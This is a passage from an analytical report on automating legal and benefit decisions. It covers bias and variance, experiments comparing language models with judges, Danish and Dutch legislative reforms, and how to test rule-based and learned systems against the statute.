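Making decisions more alike does not necessarily make them more accurate. Statisticians separate these two things by splitting the average squared error of a decision into two parts. If θ is the correct amount and X is the amount a claimant actually receives, then

E[(X − θ)²] = (E[X] − θ)² + Var(X)

The left side is the mean squared error. On the right, the first term is the squared bias, which measures how far the average decision is from the correct one. The second is the variance, which measures how much decisions scatter around their own average.

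Suppose the correct benefit is €1,000 a month. Officials award €1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of €50, so their mean squared error is 50² = 2,500, which is entirely due to variance. A program that pays everyone €950 has the same error, but all of it comes from bias. A program that pays everyone €970 has an error of 900, so by this measure it is much more accurate than the officials, even though it underpays every claimant.

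A yes-or-no decision shows more clearly who bears the errors. In another invented example, 10,000 people are all entitled to a benefit during a temporary stay abroad, and 500 of them are abroad to look after a sick relative. A hundred officials handle 100 files each, and each official wrongly refuses 5% of claimants, independently of colleagues and of the reason for the stay. If a single system decides all the files instead, it refuses all 500 carers and pays everyone else. The table counts a wrong refusal as 1 and a correct decision as 0.

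| | A hundred officials (expected) | One system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 500 | 500 |
| Of these, carers | 25 | 500 |
| Of these, other claimants | 475 | 0 |
| Squared bias, averaged over claimants | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| Variance, averaged over claimants | 0.0475 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Wrong refusals left after a fresh decision on each | 25 | 500 |

The last row assumes that everyone who was refused applies again. A second official would correct 95% of the mistakes, but the system would make the same decisions again.

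The officials' inconsistency also gives refused carers evidence of a mistake. The officials pay 475 carers and refuse 25, so a refused carer's lawyer can point to people in the same position who were paid, and a court that sees the conflict can settle what "temporary" means. The system refuses all 500, so the lawyer has no conflicting decision to cite. But if a court did correct the system's rule, it would help all 500 carers at once, whereas a hundred officials would each have to change their habits.

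Real officials are less independent than the ones in this example. They attend the same training and read the same memos, so their mistakes also tend to fall on the same people. The Harris County magistrates are somewhere in between. Each is fairly consistent, so a defendant would probably gain more from a second hearing before a different magistrate than before the same one.

### Retrieved cases and sentences

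A system can influence decisions without recommending an outcome. For *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) recruited 94 criminal law students in China, most of whom had passed the national judicial examination. The researchers discarded data from five who finished too quickly to have taken the task seriously. Each participant sentenced the same four defendants after reading a set of earlier cases that a retrieval system had supposedly found.

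The researchers manipulated these lists. For each crime, they took 30 relevant cases and grouped them by sentence into ten light, ten medium and ten harsh cases. A control list contained two cases from each group, a light list three light and three medium cases, and a harsh list three medium and three harsh cases. Participants received a randomly chosen type of list for each crime.

| Crime | Average sentence in months: light list | Control list | Harsh list | p-value, harsh against control |
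|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 6.74 | 5.73 | 7.28 | 0.129 |
| Robbery | 32.93 | 37.10 | 49.60 | 0.024 |
| Rape | 30.53 | 34.00 | 38.68 | 0.042 |
| Murder | 136.53 | 135.08 | 161.45 | 0.008 |

Compared with the control list, the harsh list raised the average sentence by about 34% for robbery, 14% for rape and 20% for murder. The light list made no significant difference for any of the crimes. Sentence lengths are usually skewed, so adding a very long sentence to a list may change the impression it gives more than adding a very short one. Only the result for murder would pass a strict correction for testing four crimes at once, which requires a p-value below 0.0125.

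In the injury case, ten participants chose supervision or short detention, which are milder than imprisonment. Six of them had the harsh list, four had the control list and none had the light list. All ten said the retrieved cases had influenced them, and some reasoned that their defendant had done much less harm than the defendants in those cases. A harsh list can therefore lead some people to choose milder sentences and others to choose harsher ones, which makes decisions less alike.

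Wang and colleagues' experiment shows that retrieval can shift sentences, but not whether it narrows the differences between judges, because it had no comparison group without a retrieved list. They also caution that their student participants lack practical experience of sentencing. If judges respond as the students did, a skewed ranking would matter most where all judges consult the same kind of system, as China's highest court requires.

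### Language models as judges

Several experiments compare language models with human decision-makers. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The question was whether a general who had supported an army that committed war crimes was guilty of aiding and abetting those crimes. The experiment varied whether the precedent supported upholding or reversing the conviction. It also varied the general's character, which had no bearing on the legal question. He either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

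The judges tended to discount the precedent and were more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, much as law students had in another run of the experiment. In an earlier version of the work, Posner and Saran (2025) report that they tried and failed to prompt the model to decide more like the judges.

Later experiments also found that models decide more consistently than humans. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture that Posner gave in April 2026, describes a test about which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and without error. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared three models with laypeople, lawyers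 and judges in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The models' answers varied far less than the humans'. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide justly, whereas the human participants balanced the two.

Open terms are a harder test because they have no single correct answer. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models from six companies for the reasonable amount of 25 things, such as the hours of notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs. They asked each model each question twenty times and compared the answers with a survey of 500 people, about half of whom estimated the reasonable amount while the rest gave the ideal one. The models' answers broadly matched human opinion but were more alike than people's, and the models sometimes treated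 a variable standard as a fixed rule. Their answers also favoured the government and corporations more than people's did.

In this last respect, standardisation could amount to imposing a rule. If every tenant's complaint received the answer "24 hours", the model would have replaced "reasonable notice" with a number. The experiment may exaggerate this tendency, because Patel and colleagues asked for only a figure and gave no facts about the tenant, the landlord or the repair, whereas an official would normally supply a whole file.

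Models can also be inconsistent. In *Prompting from the bench* (2025), which tested models on the ordinary meaning of legal language, some gave the same judgement for most inputs regardless of the scenario, and even GPT-4 could change its answer when the question was reworded. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked models whether a party should break a contract, on economically identical facts, and found large differences between suppliers. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. All the models correctly calculated the point at which breaking the contract would be profitable, so they disagreed about whether a party ought to do it.

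Using a single model can therefore make decisions more uniform within an office, while decisions diverge between offices that use different models. It's also hard to say how much this affects outcomes. *Generative Gap Filling* criticises an earlier experiment for reporting how much models' answers varied but not how often the final verdict changed. Different answers can still lead to the same verdict, since a landlord who gave no notice loses whether reasonable notice is estimated at 20 hours or 30.

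There is more evidence about writing, but it comes from outside the law. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that differences in the complexity of online writing fell sharply after the launch of ChatGPT, and that rewriting a text with a language model made its style more uniform while preserving its meaning. Judgments that merely sound alike would do little harm, but *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) finds that AI-written peer reviews are changing the criteria that reviewers apply to scientific papers. Something similar could happen if models drafted the reasons for refusing permits and officials came to treat the considerations in those drafts as the ones that count. Uniformity may be avoidable, since *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses a mathematical model to identify conditions under which a personalised assistant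 preserves the differences between writers.

### Individual justice

One objection to standardisation is that it can deny people a decision based on their own circumstances. Katz and Zamir's results suggest that this could happen even when a model has read the whole file, if it is told to follow the law and interprets that instruction too strictly. All the models they tested have newer successors, which may behave differently.

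Defenders of standardisation can reply that human attention to circumstances is also unequal, and that discretion can reward people for something other than the merits of their case. The judges in the war crimes experiment were kinder to a defendant who had behaved well after the war, although this was legally irrelevant. A claimant who writes a moving letter may do better than one with the same problem who writes badly.

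Manchanda and colleagues outline a compromise in which officials follow a rule in most cases, apply a flexible standard in types of case identified beforehand, and may depart from the rule when the data are wrong or the facts are unusual. This works well if the unusual cases are easy to recognise. It would have missed the difference between the two assault cases in Harris County, because the data did not show it. The compromise therefore depends on whether users can record what the standard questions miss and whether they actually override the system.

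### Law tied to past decisions

The legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt has made the best-known argument that automation prevents the law from developing. *Code-Driven Law* (Hildebrandt, 2020) argues that code "scales the past" and "freezes the future" because programmers must fix the meaning of open terms before a program runs. They can draw only on past decisions and the situations they foresee, and nobody can foresee every relevant situation, partly because people change their behaviour in response to rules and predictions.

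If an epidemic closed the borders and stranded benefit claimants abroad for two months, an official could still treat the stay as temporary, but a program with a 28-day limit would stop the payments until somebody changed the code.

Hildebrandt also argues that legal certainty is not the same as consistency. People must be able to foresee the consequences of their actions, but also to contest how an authority interprets a rule. The law serves justice and policy goals as well as certainty, and these aims sometimes conflict. Somebody has to weigh them in each case, and a system that always puts certainty first sacrifices the other aims when they conflict with it.

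Hildebrandt argues that developers who keep a machine learning system up to date by training it on new decisions must still specify how it responds to what it has learned, for instance by setting a threshold, and that this makes the system more complicated without giving it the flexibility of an open term. McBride notes that retraining can be expensive and that failing to retrain increases the risk of freezing the law. Retraining also helps little when the new decisions come from the system itself, as with the model that learned the old 28-day limit.

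Another reply is that law is often slow to change without computers too. Courts follow old precedents, and officials keep to old habits long after a statute has changed. Once the legislator has decided on a change, updating a single program may be faster than getting a hundred officials to adopt it. This reply is convincing when somebody has already noticed the problem and chosen a solution, as when parliament raises an age limit. It is less convincing for problems that are noticed only because a decision-maker departs from the usual answer.

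Such departures matter most in common law countries, where judges' decisions make law. Valvoda and colleagues argue that a model trained on past legal material cannot actively develop the law. The federal judges who discounted the precedent in the war crimes case may have been wrong, but their decisions would have given a higher court a reason to reconsider it, whereas those of a court staffed by copies of GPT-4o would not. Valvoda and colleagues also worry that automated courts could apply a new precedent across the whole legal system before anyone has had time to test it, so that even a small mistake in land or contract law could do great damage.

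### Dependence on one or two suppliers

Standardisation can also concentrate power. At present, legal expertise is spread among many judges and lawyers who work separately and check one another. Valvoda and colleagues warn that software could reduce the number of independent decision-makers, and that the costs of switching could leave one or two suppliers dominating the market. McBride calls the suppliers "new seats of power" because they determine what law their products communicate, to whom and at what price. The contract experiment shows that a legal advice service that replaced GPT-5 with Claude Opus 4.1 would have reversed its usual advice without any change in the law.

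Valvoda and colleagues think the danger is smaller for lawyers than for judges, because law firms compete and can choose different tools. They suggest that human review would help in courts, although more review would make decisions slower and more expensive. McBride expects that training, designs that make users stop and think, and lawyers' professional duty of independence will reduce overreliance.

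Competition protects a client who can go to another firm, but it does little for a benefit claimant, who cannot choose the municipality's software. Rival products may also share weaknesses because, as Patel and colleagues explain, their developers train them by similar methods on overlapping web text. Where the products do differ, as they did on breach of contract, using several suppliers brings back the unequal treatment that standardisation was meant to remove.

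The main reason for having more than one supplier is therefore to keep checks independent. If a municipality and the committee that hears objections use the same model, the committee will probably repeat the municipality's mistakes, much as the system in the invented example refused the same 500 carers again. A committee that works without the model, or with a very different one, is more likely to find those mistakes.

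### When standardisation is unwanted

Standardisation is unwanted when it produces the same answer in cases that the law treats as different. An agency can test for this by changing one legally relevant fact in a set of files, such as the reason for a stay abroad, and checking whether the system's answer changes when it should. The agency should also change legally irrelevant facts, such as the tone of the claimant's letter, and check that the answer stays the same.

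An agency should find out who suffers from a system's errors as well as how many errors there are. For example, it can have independent officials decide a random sample of files again without seeing the system's answer. If it finds that the system is wrong about nearly every carer, it has to correct the rule or decide carers' cases in another way, even if the overall error rate has fallen.

The right degree of uniformity also depends on the provision. Everyone should get the same answer under an age limit or a fixed fine. When the courts have not yet settled what an open term means, a system can reasonably standardise the questions and the evidence, but fixing the outcome would end the disagreements from which courts learn what the term should mean. There is less reason to leave a point open in the software once the courts have settled it.

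Finally, somebody must have enough information and independence to reach a different decision. Nobody does if every later reviewer sees only the facts the system recorded or relies on the same model.

In Harris County, these criteria would support requiring every magistrate to consider the same factors and record how serious the violence was, but not replacing the magistrates' different habits with one formula based on the existing data. That formula would treat the two assault cases as identical.

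## Can the rules be controlled before a system goes into use?

In the invented municipality, there were several chances to find the 28-day limit before the program stopped anyone's benefit. Parliament could have explained what it meant by "temporary". The municipality could have published the analyst's specification, or run the program on old files and compared the results with the officials' decisions. At that stage, a correction would have meant changing a few lines of text. With the program in use, it would take a new software release and back payments to 200 people.

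When Oskamp and Tragter called for an ex ante evaluation, they had in mind checks made before a system goes into use. Governments have since tried several such checks, but they know much more about whether officials follow the new procedures than about whether the people who receive the decisions get better ones.

### Denmark's digital-ready legislation

In January 2018, all the parties in the Danish parliament agreed that new legislation should be digital-ready, meaning that authorities can carry it out with computers. The requirement covers bills introduced since 1 July 2018. *Evaluering af indsatsen for at gøre lovgivningen digitaliseringsklar* (2021), an official evaluation of the policy, lists the seven principles that drafters have to follow as far as possible:

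1. The rules are simple and clear.
2. Authorities can communicate digitally with citizens and businesses.
3. Computers can process cases wholly or partly automatically, with respect for people's legal rights.
4. Authorities share concepts and reuse existing data.
5. Authorities handle data safely and openly.
6. Authorities use the public IT infrastructure that already exists.
7. The rules allow authorities to use IT to prevent fraud and errors.

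A drafter who applied these principles to the "temporary" stay abroad would probably replace the word with a number of days, because the third principle favours objective criteria. The fourth principle would encourage the drafter to define departure as the population register does, so that the municipality could use the register's dates.

A special secretariat checks the drafts. It goes through the government's legislative programme and asks the ministries for the bills that are likely to matter for implementation. Each ministry sends its draft before the public consultation, and the secretariat recommends changes to the provisions or the explanatory notes. The notes must describe what the bill means for IT systems, the organisation of the authorities, data protection and citizens. A ministry may depart from a principle, but it must give its reasons in the notes. The secretariat also offers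 earlier advice on nearly 20 major bills a year.

Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Afdækning af indsatsen for digitaliseringsklar lovgivning* (2025), a review by the Danish agency that houses the secretariat, reports that ministries follow about 80% of the recommendations. The agency compared the consultation draft of each bill with the version that reached parliament. The figure includes recommendations that a ministry followed only in part, and a ministry can also comply by describing an IT risk more fully in the notes, without changing the rule that citizens face. The 80% is good evidence that ministries take the secretariat seriously, but finding out whether the policy improves decisions would require comparing those made under digital-ready acts with those made under older ones.

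The 2021 evaluation relied mainly on the views of ministry staff, interest groups and researchers. Most of the heads of legislation interviewed thought the policy had helped at least to some extent to achieve its goals, such as respecting legal rights and making life easier for citizens and businesses, but they found it hard to show results. By the time the heads of legislation drafted a bill, a political agreement had often settled the essential choices, which left little room for the principles.

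Four years later, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen still found that ministries did not always consider implementation early. They could reach the drafting stage without having tested their assumptions about the data, the necessary IT work or the timetable. According to Lokin, the Danish guidance recommends that lawyers, IT architects and designers work on a bill together from the start, but only as inspiration. Ministries can therefore skip the early work that would reduce the need for the mandatory late check.

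Older acts have changed little. In 2021 no ministry was working systematically through its existing legislation, and the agency reported the same in 2025.

### When the legislator adopts the limit

Digital-ready legislation can remove the discretion that protects people in unusual circumstances. Lokin criticises the Danish policy for focusing on how to automate as much as possible, which may leave officials too little room to weigh individual cases. The policy would then produce the unwanted standardisation that design-stage control should prevent.

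Danish ministries can keep discretion in their rules. Under the third principle, criteria should be objective only where that makes sense and no professional judgement is needed, and Digitaliseringsstyrelsen accepts that there can be good reasons to depart from the principle. However, the examples that the agency presents as successes reduce discretion. In one, each authority used to decide for itself what information would justify exempting someone who could not use a compulsory online service. Since 2023, an authority can exempt people because they are already exempt from receiving digital post. The agency praises this rule because it is easier to understand, makes decisions more uniform and leaves nothing to discretion. The rule helps people who have the earlier exemption, but not those who can read a digital letter and still get stuck in a complicated online form.

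Another Danish example shows how the wish to automate can change the substance of a law. Cameras in low-emission zones read the number plates of lorries, buses and vans, and a computer checks them against the motor register. The register identifies a vehicle's owner but not who was driving. The act therefore makes the owner liable unless the driver accepts responsibility, which allows the authority to send fines almost automatically.

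Parliament adopted that liability rule openly, so it is not a case of rule-imposition. The same would be true if parliament wrote the 28-day limit into the invented statute, because members could debate the limit and voters could hold them responsible for it. But the program's reading of "temporary" would then be correct, so the claimant who spends six weeks with a sick mother would lose the argument in court that the program had misread the word.

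A statute can also use an objective criterion without making it the only route to a benefit. During the covid-19 pandemic, Denmark paid 1,000 kroner to everyone who had received a public support benefit for April 2020. According to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, the authorities could identify the recipients from existing data and paid 2.2 million people within eight days. People who received nothing because of an error in the records could apply separately.

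The invented statute could work similarly. Every stay of up to 28 days would count as temporary, and an official would decide about longer stays after asking for the reason. Of the 1,000 claimants in the earlier example, the computer could settle 700 cases if it had their return dates, and it would wrongly continue payment in ten of them. Officials would handle the other 300, including the 180 people who lost payments under the old program even though their long stays were temporary. This version automates most of the work, but the municipality has to keep enough staff for the rest.

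### Better Rules

In 2018 a New Zealand government team tried to find out what it would take to produce legislation that computers can use. The project, Better Rules, belongs to a movement called Rules as Code, although COHUBICOL notes that the term has no settled meaning. The team tried to turn two existing acts into rules that a machine could process.

This proved difficult because nobody had designed the acts or the policy behind them for that purpose. The team concluded that policy makers, legislative drafters, service designers and programmers should develop a measure together, and that doing so improves legislation even when a computer will never apply it. It also found that some laws are unsuitable for digital execution.

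Lokin summarises the project's practical advice for drafters. An act should state what has to happen and leave the technical method open. It should keep the conditions for a benefit separate from the calculation of the amount, and avoid definitions that contain further definitions. For example, a drafter might create a circular definition by defining "temporary stay" as an absence during which the claimant remains a "resident", and "resident" as a person who is absent only temporarily. A programmer would discover the problem as soon as the program had to determine whether someone was a resident, and a drafter working with the programmer could still correct it.

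Better Rules was an exploratory project without a comparison group, so it cannot show how much better mixed teams do. In the bankruptcy experiment by Escher and colleagues, most mixed teams still built faulty tools, but their law students could not change the statute. When a term is hard to code, a team that includes the drafter can also amend the bill or tell the minister that an official should decide.

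New Zealand did not make the approach part of its ordinary lawmaking. According to Lokin, the national guidelines for legislation never included the conclusions about drafting. A newer plan for digital government requires rules in machine-readable form, but it is unclear whether drafters will have to write differently as a result.

### The specification file

Even a well-drafted act leaves choices to the people who build the system. The Dutch Council of State, which advises on bills before parliament considers them, proposed in 2021 that the government keep a public "specification file" recording those choices. In Lokin's account, the Council wanted the file to answer four questions. The table shows what the invented municipality might write about the "temporary" stay abroad.

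| Question | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Who turns the provision into decision rules? | A policy lawyer and a benefits official propose the rule, and the municipal executive approves it. The supplier refers any gap back to them. |
| Which considerations matter, and how does the authority apply them? | Length is easy to check, but illness in the family can justify a long stay. Payment continues automatically for 28 days. An official decides about longer stays. |
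| How does the authority record and publish its choices? | It publishes the rule beside the section of the act, together with the data the rule needs: departure, return and reason. |
| How does the authority keep the software or its decision rules working properly over time? | Staff run a fixed set of test cases before every release. A missing return date leads to a letter, and payment continues meanwhile. The lawyer reviews the rule after each amendment or relevant judgment. |

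Filling in this table would have exposed most of the problems in the invented municipality. Someone with authority would have had to approve the limit, and the analyst would have had to explain why longer stays had stopped qualifying. Listing the data would have shown that a field for the reason was missing.

A municipality could still choose a strict limit. The file might record that the executive considered carers and still decided to stop their payments after 28 days. A carer, a councillor or a judge would then know who had made the decision and could compare the reasons with the statute. For old systems whose decision rules cannot be traced, such as the Dutch child benefit and tax systems, an agency would first have to reconstruct the rules from the code.

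A specification file could also become too long for anyone to read. A programmer needs every date format, while a member of parliament needs to see the few choices that change who receives a benefit. An agency could mark the decision rules that interpret an open term and list them separately. But someone would have to choose which rules to list, and an analyst who believed that "temporary" obviously meant 28 days would leave that interpretation out.

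### What the Dutch government and parliament have done

The cabinet has not introduced the specification file. In 2018, the Council of State advised lawmakers to consider implementation and IT from the start. The cabinet answered that it would take the advice into account in its digital government agenda. It never gave a full response to the 2021 proposal either. The responsible state secretary wrote in a letter that IT staff should not make choices on their own authority that belong with an organisation's leadership but, as Lokin observes, did not make clear how the government would enforce this.

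The government's general guide to preparing policy and legislation, the Beleidskompas ("policy compass"), includes a method that could help. Drafters and implementing agencies can use it to analyse a bill together and simulate its digital execution. The guide is compulsory, but a 2024 evaluation found that many officials did not know it well or lacked the skills and time to use it properly. Lokin writes that ministries mostly treat it as a form to complete so that a bill can get onto the calendar. They have hardly used the part about digital execution, although the government announced experiments with it in 2025.

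Parliament has shown more interest. The upper house adopted Senator Veldhoen's motion to ask the legislator to write out the framework for the code behind a statute, so that members can discuss it with the bill. The research centre of the Ministry of Justice and Security is studying how this could work. The motion is close to the idea of a specification file, but it does not set how much detail members should debate.

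In July 2025, two members of the lower house, Six Dijkstra and Kathmann, presented a Digital Test, which gives members a common set of ten points to raise when they assess a bill before voting. A committee on digital affairs had prepared for it with a technical briefing and fact sheets by academics. The test is voluntary, so a bill with serious digital consequences may pass untested if no member or assistant takes an interest.

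### Lokin's proposals

Lokin argues in her June 2026 lecture that the order of work is part of the problem. Dutch lawmaking still resembles the waterfall model of software development, in which one group finishes a stage before another begins the next. Agencies usually start implementing a bill after the lower house has passed it. If they then find that a provision cannot work, they have to postpone it, abandon it or build something that departs from the text.

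Her remedy starts inside the ministries. The Ministry of Justice and Security reviews bills shortly before they go to the cabinet, when little in them can still be changed. She would have those reviewers guide mixed teams at the beginning and leave the thorough final check to the Council of State. Drafters and agency staff would also need time for this work. In experiments she took part in at the Ministry of Finance and the Tax Administration, the drafters had fixed deadlines for their bills and the agency staff had a full list of IT tasks, so neither group had time set aside to work with the other.

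She would extend the specification file to ministerial regulations and policy rules, since an act often leaves the details to them. Each change in the law would produce a matching new version of the specifications. In the invented municipality, staff would then have seen immediately that parliament's amendment for carers conflicted with the 28-day rule, but the supplier would not have released the correction any sooner.

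Lokin proposes that agencies publish their interpretations of open terms as policy rules before anyone turns them into code. At present, agencies often keep these interpretations in internal documents or even in database queries. She concludes that a computer should not make a decision automatically if the agency cannot or should not write down an objective interpretation. Dutch law also requires an authority to depart from its own policy rule when special circumstances would make the outcome disproportionate, so the program needs a way to pass such cases to an official.

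Lokin wants the Digital Test to become a compulsory part of the lower house's procedure for bills with digital consequences. The house would appoint members as rapporteurs to study those bills in depth. Lokin also wants more staff and more members of parliament, and points out that the number of members has not changed since 1956.

Lokin considers putting these duties into an act on digital legislation, but sees two difficulties. First, parliament could ignore the procedure, because a later act can depart from an ordinary one. Second, it is unclear what should happen to a statute that skipped the procedure, since cancelling every decision based on it could harm the people it was meant to help. New Zealand's Regulatory Standards Act of 2025, which sets general standards for lawmaking, avoids the second problem by leaving non-compliant legislation valid, but compliance then depends on goodwill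 again. In the short term, Lokin prefers a political agreement between coalition and opposition on the Danish model, with its own budget. Denmark has a long tradition of such agreements, which she links to its minority governments, so a Dutch version might have less authority.

The proposals require money and time from organisations that are short of both. When managers have asked her what they would gain from working differently, she has replied that the rule of law needs protection whether or not the investment pays for itself. That is a strong argument against ignoring the statute because compliance is expensive, but it is less useful to a ministry that has to decide which ten of its forty bills should get a mixed team. The ministry could sensibly start with bills that contain an open term, have many addressees and come with a plan to automate the decision.

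### Analysing a statute before coding it

Agencies can control the rules themselves without waiting for parliament to change its procedures. The Dutch Tax Administration developed an approach called *wendbare wetsuitvoering*, or agile execution of legislation, because the annual tax plan usually contains about fifty measures that have to work by the next tax year. Its staff first break a provision down into conditions, data and steps. They record every interpretation and mark each place where the law leaves discretion. Then they write the decision rules, link each one to the provision it comes from, and test the rules on concrete situations.

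One of the tools, ALEF, lets specialists write rules in a restricted form of Dutch that lawyers can read and software can convert into code. This removes a step at which a programmer might misunderstand the specification. The specialists' interpretation of the law can still be wrong, because the software converts whatever rule they write, whether it is a 28-day limit or an age limit.

Lokin demonstrates the method on a Dutch provision that allows a municipality to pay a supplement to people who have had a low income for a long time. The municipality has to consider the person's abilities and their efforts to earn more. The rules include a condition that the supplement has been judged necessary in the person's circumstances, and an official tells the system whether that condition is met. The computer can check the person's age and earlier supplements and process the rest of the application.

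The same technique would work for the "temporary" stay. Let *d* be the number of days abroad, and let *J* be true if an official has judged the stay temporary after considering the reason. The rule is then:

payment continues ⇔ (*d* ≤ 28) or *J*

This rule, unlike the programmer's unusable exception for carers, has the official's judgement as an input, so the system must prompt the official for it before it can refuse a longer stay.

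Traceability also makes a system easier to change. If every decision rule links to its legal source, staff can list the rules that depend on an amended section. They can also trace a surprising decision back to the statute and check whether the statute supports it. Lokin notes that UWV's quality management, which failed to prevent the errors in incapacity benefits, had no visible process in which lawyers, benefits staff and IT specialists validated such choices together. That is consistent with her argument, but much of the trouble at UWV came from manual mistakes that traceable code would not have prevented.

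The analysis takes a lot of work and is hard to scale up. RegelRecht, a project at the Dutch Ministry of the Interior, therefore uses AI to extract draft specifications from legislation. Lokin supports this use but wants a mixed team to check the results against the letter and spirit of the law. This check is essential for open terms, because a language model that has to produce a precise rule may supply a number that parliament deliberately left out.

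### Questions for the developers

*Responsible automatically processable regulation* (Guitton, Mayer and colleagues, 2024) offers developers a framework of 13 types of issue, each with questions to ask while planning a project. The questions include who gave the programmers their instructions, how programmers sought advice when in doubt, and whether the system can follow changes in the law and in social norms. The framework also suggests what a team can do about each issue it finds.

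In the method for vague terms, several people with different backgrounds read the legislation separately, mark the vague passages and write down what they think each one means. They then try to agree on a common interpretation in a controlled form of ordinary language. If they fail, they record the disagreement and build all the suggested interpretations into the system. The system can then compare the results, warn the user that another reading is possible or send the case to a person.

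In the invented municipality, one reader might judge a stay by its length and another by its reason. On the earlier figures, they would disagree about 190 of the 1,000 claimants: the 180 whose long stays were justified and the ten who had moved abroad but came back within 28 days. An official could examine those 190 files. The readers' different backgrounds matter because the method would fail if they all worked in the same office and had learned the same four-week habit.

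The experiment by Witt and colleagues supports the order of these steps, because agreeing on key terms aligned the coders' vocabulary much more than their rules. A team that agrees on a glossary and then divides up the coding would miss the remaining differences.

Guitton and colleagues derived their issues from the literature and from interviews about ten real projects. This shows that the issues occur in practice, but not that a team will avoid them by answering the framework's questions. The researchers ask users of the framework to publish what it helped them identify in advance, what they changed and what they overlooked. Such reports would be more informative than a completed checklist, but few agencies will want to publish the problems they missed.

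Governments have similar tools for automated decisions in general. The Dutch human rights assessment, which Utrecht University developed with the Ministry of the Interior, uses open questions to start a discussion among the people involved. Canada's federal government uses a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places a planned system on one of four levels. Higher levels have stricter requirements, and at the top two a person must make the final decision. A score is harder to ignore than a discussion, but the department answers the questions itself and may underestimate the effects.

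An impact assessment is also broader than a legal analysis. It can show that a system affects people with little money and that mistakes would be hard to reverse. But it will probably not show that the program ends a "temporary" stay on day 29, unless somebody has already traced that rule to the statute. An agency therefore needs the assessment to decide how much scrutiny a system deserves, and the structured analysis to carry it out.

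### Test cases that come from the statute

The testers in the invented municipality found no errors because they compared the program with its specification, which contained the same limit. Test cases can catch such a mistake only if somebody works out the expected answers from the statute without looking at the specification. An experienced official and a lawyer could have written these four in an hour:

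| Test case | Correct result under the statute | Program's result |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks' holiday, return date given | Payment continues | Payment continues |
| Three weeks' holiday, return date blank and return not reported | Payment continues | Payment stops on day 29 |
| Six weeks with a sick mother | Payment continues | Payment stops on day 29 |
| Moved abroad for good, plans failed, back after two weeks | Payment stops | Payment continues |

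The program fails three of the four. It would pass almost any number of tests that use ordinary holidays and completed forms, so a high pass rate means little unless the test cases include people who differ in legally relevant ways.

Old files are another source of test cases. Guitton and colleagues include in their framework the question of whether the system's results match the way people have applied the same law. The municipality could let the program process last year's files without paying or refusing anybody, and have officials examine every result that differs from the original decision. A difference does not prove that the program is wrong, since officials make mistakes too. If the old paper forms had a field for the reason and the new screen does not, the comparison will also show that this information is missing.

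### Systems that learn from data

These methods are much less effective when a system learns from examples, because there is no decision rule for staff to link to a legal provision. A specification file can still record who selected the data, what the labels meant and who set the threshold. For the model trained on the old program's decisions, a lawyer who read a description of the labels might have noticed that "not temporary" meant only that payment had stopped. But the file could not list the considerations that led to a particular refusal.

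For this reason, Lokin opposes using self-learning algorithms, including generative AI, to make the actual decision about a person's rights. In her view, such a decision must rest on rules based on legislation and on specified data about that person, not on probabilities drawn from other people's histories. An authority that cannot see how the algorithm works also cannot give proper reasons for its decision. Where supervisors use models to choose files for inspection, she wants them to also state which data and indicators they chose. In more recent work that Lokin cites, Zouridis is more open to AI in individual decisions and expects agencies to learn continuously from the results.

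An agency that does use a learned system has to judge it by its answers. It needs case files that officials have decided afresh, because testing against past decisions would give the model a better score for copying past mistakes. It can then change one fact at a time, as described earlier for unwanted standardisation, and check whether the answer changes when the law requires it to. With a language model, staff should also reword the question and run it repeatedly, since a single good answer may not recur.

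The number of test files matters for each group of people separately. Suppose a system wrongly refuses a proportion *p* of carers. The chance that it makes no mistake in *n* independently chosen carers' files is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest error rate that a perfect test result can reasonably leave open:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

After 300 correct decisions, the true error rate could still be about 1%, and after 60 it could be about 5%. In the earlier example, 500 of the 10,000 claimants were carers, so a random sample of 200 files would contain about ten carers. Even if the system got all ten right, it might be refusing 26% of carers. The agency should therefore pick extra files from small groups that the law treats differently.

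Errors that affect every member of a group are much easier to find. A system that refuses every carer fails on the first carer's file, so a few well-chosen cases can expose the error before launch. Finding errors that affect only some members of a group, such as carers who describe their situation in poor Dutch, requires large samples.

An agency also has to repeat the tests. A rule-based program changes only when somebody edits it, but the supplier of a language model may replace the model even when the statute and the agency's instructions stay the same. Guitton and colleagues recommend re-evaluating every project at regular intervals, including after it goes into use. A contract could require the supplier to announce each new version and let the agency run its test files before switching.

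These tests all depend on somebody thinking of the right case beforehand. The municipality can choose extra carers' files because it knows carers matter. Before an epidemic closed the borders, nobody would have written a test for claimants stranded abroad. The first person who could notice that problem would be the official who opens a stranded claimant's file.

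## Can the person who uses a system correct it?

An official who opens the stranded claimant's file can see that a 28-day limit makes no sense while the borders are closed. Many agencies and courts that use decision support systems rely on a person like this to make the final decision and, if necessary, override the system's recommendation. An override can help the claimant the same day, without waiting for a new software release, which may take a year.

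### What an official needs

Suppose the invented municipality changes its program so that on day 29 it only recommends stopping the benefit, and an official has to confirm. To correct the program's mistake about the claimant with the sick mother, the official has to know about the mother. The form has no box for the reason, so unless the claimant writes or telephones, the official sees only the two dates the program used and has no grounds for rejecting its recommendation.

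The official also needs time and authority. Someone who must close sixty files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, which is enough to confirm a recommendation but not to reach a claimant abroad and ask for a doctor's letter. If only a team leader can continue the payment, or the software accepts only a return date, an official who knows the right answer may be unable to enter it.

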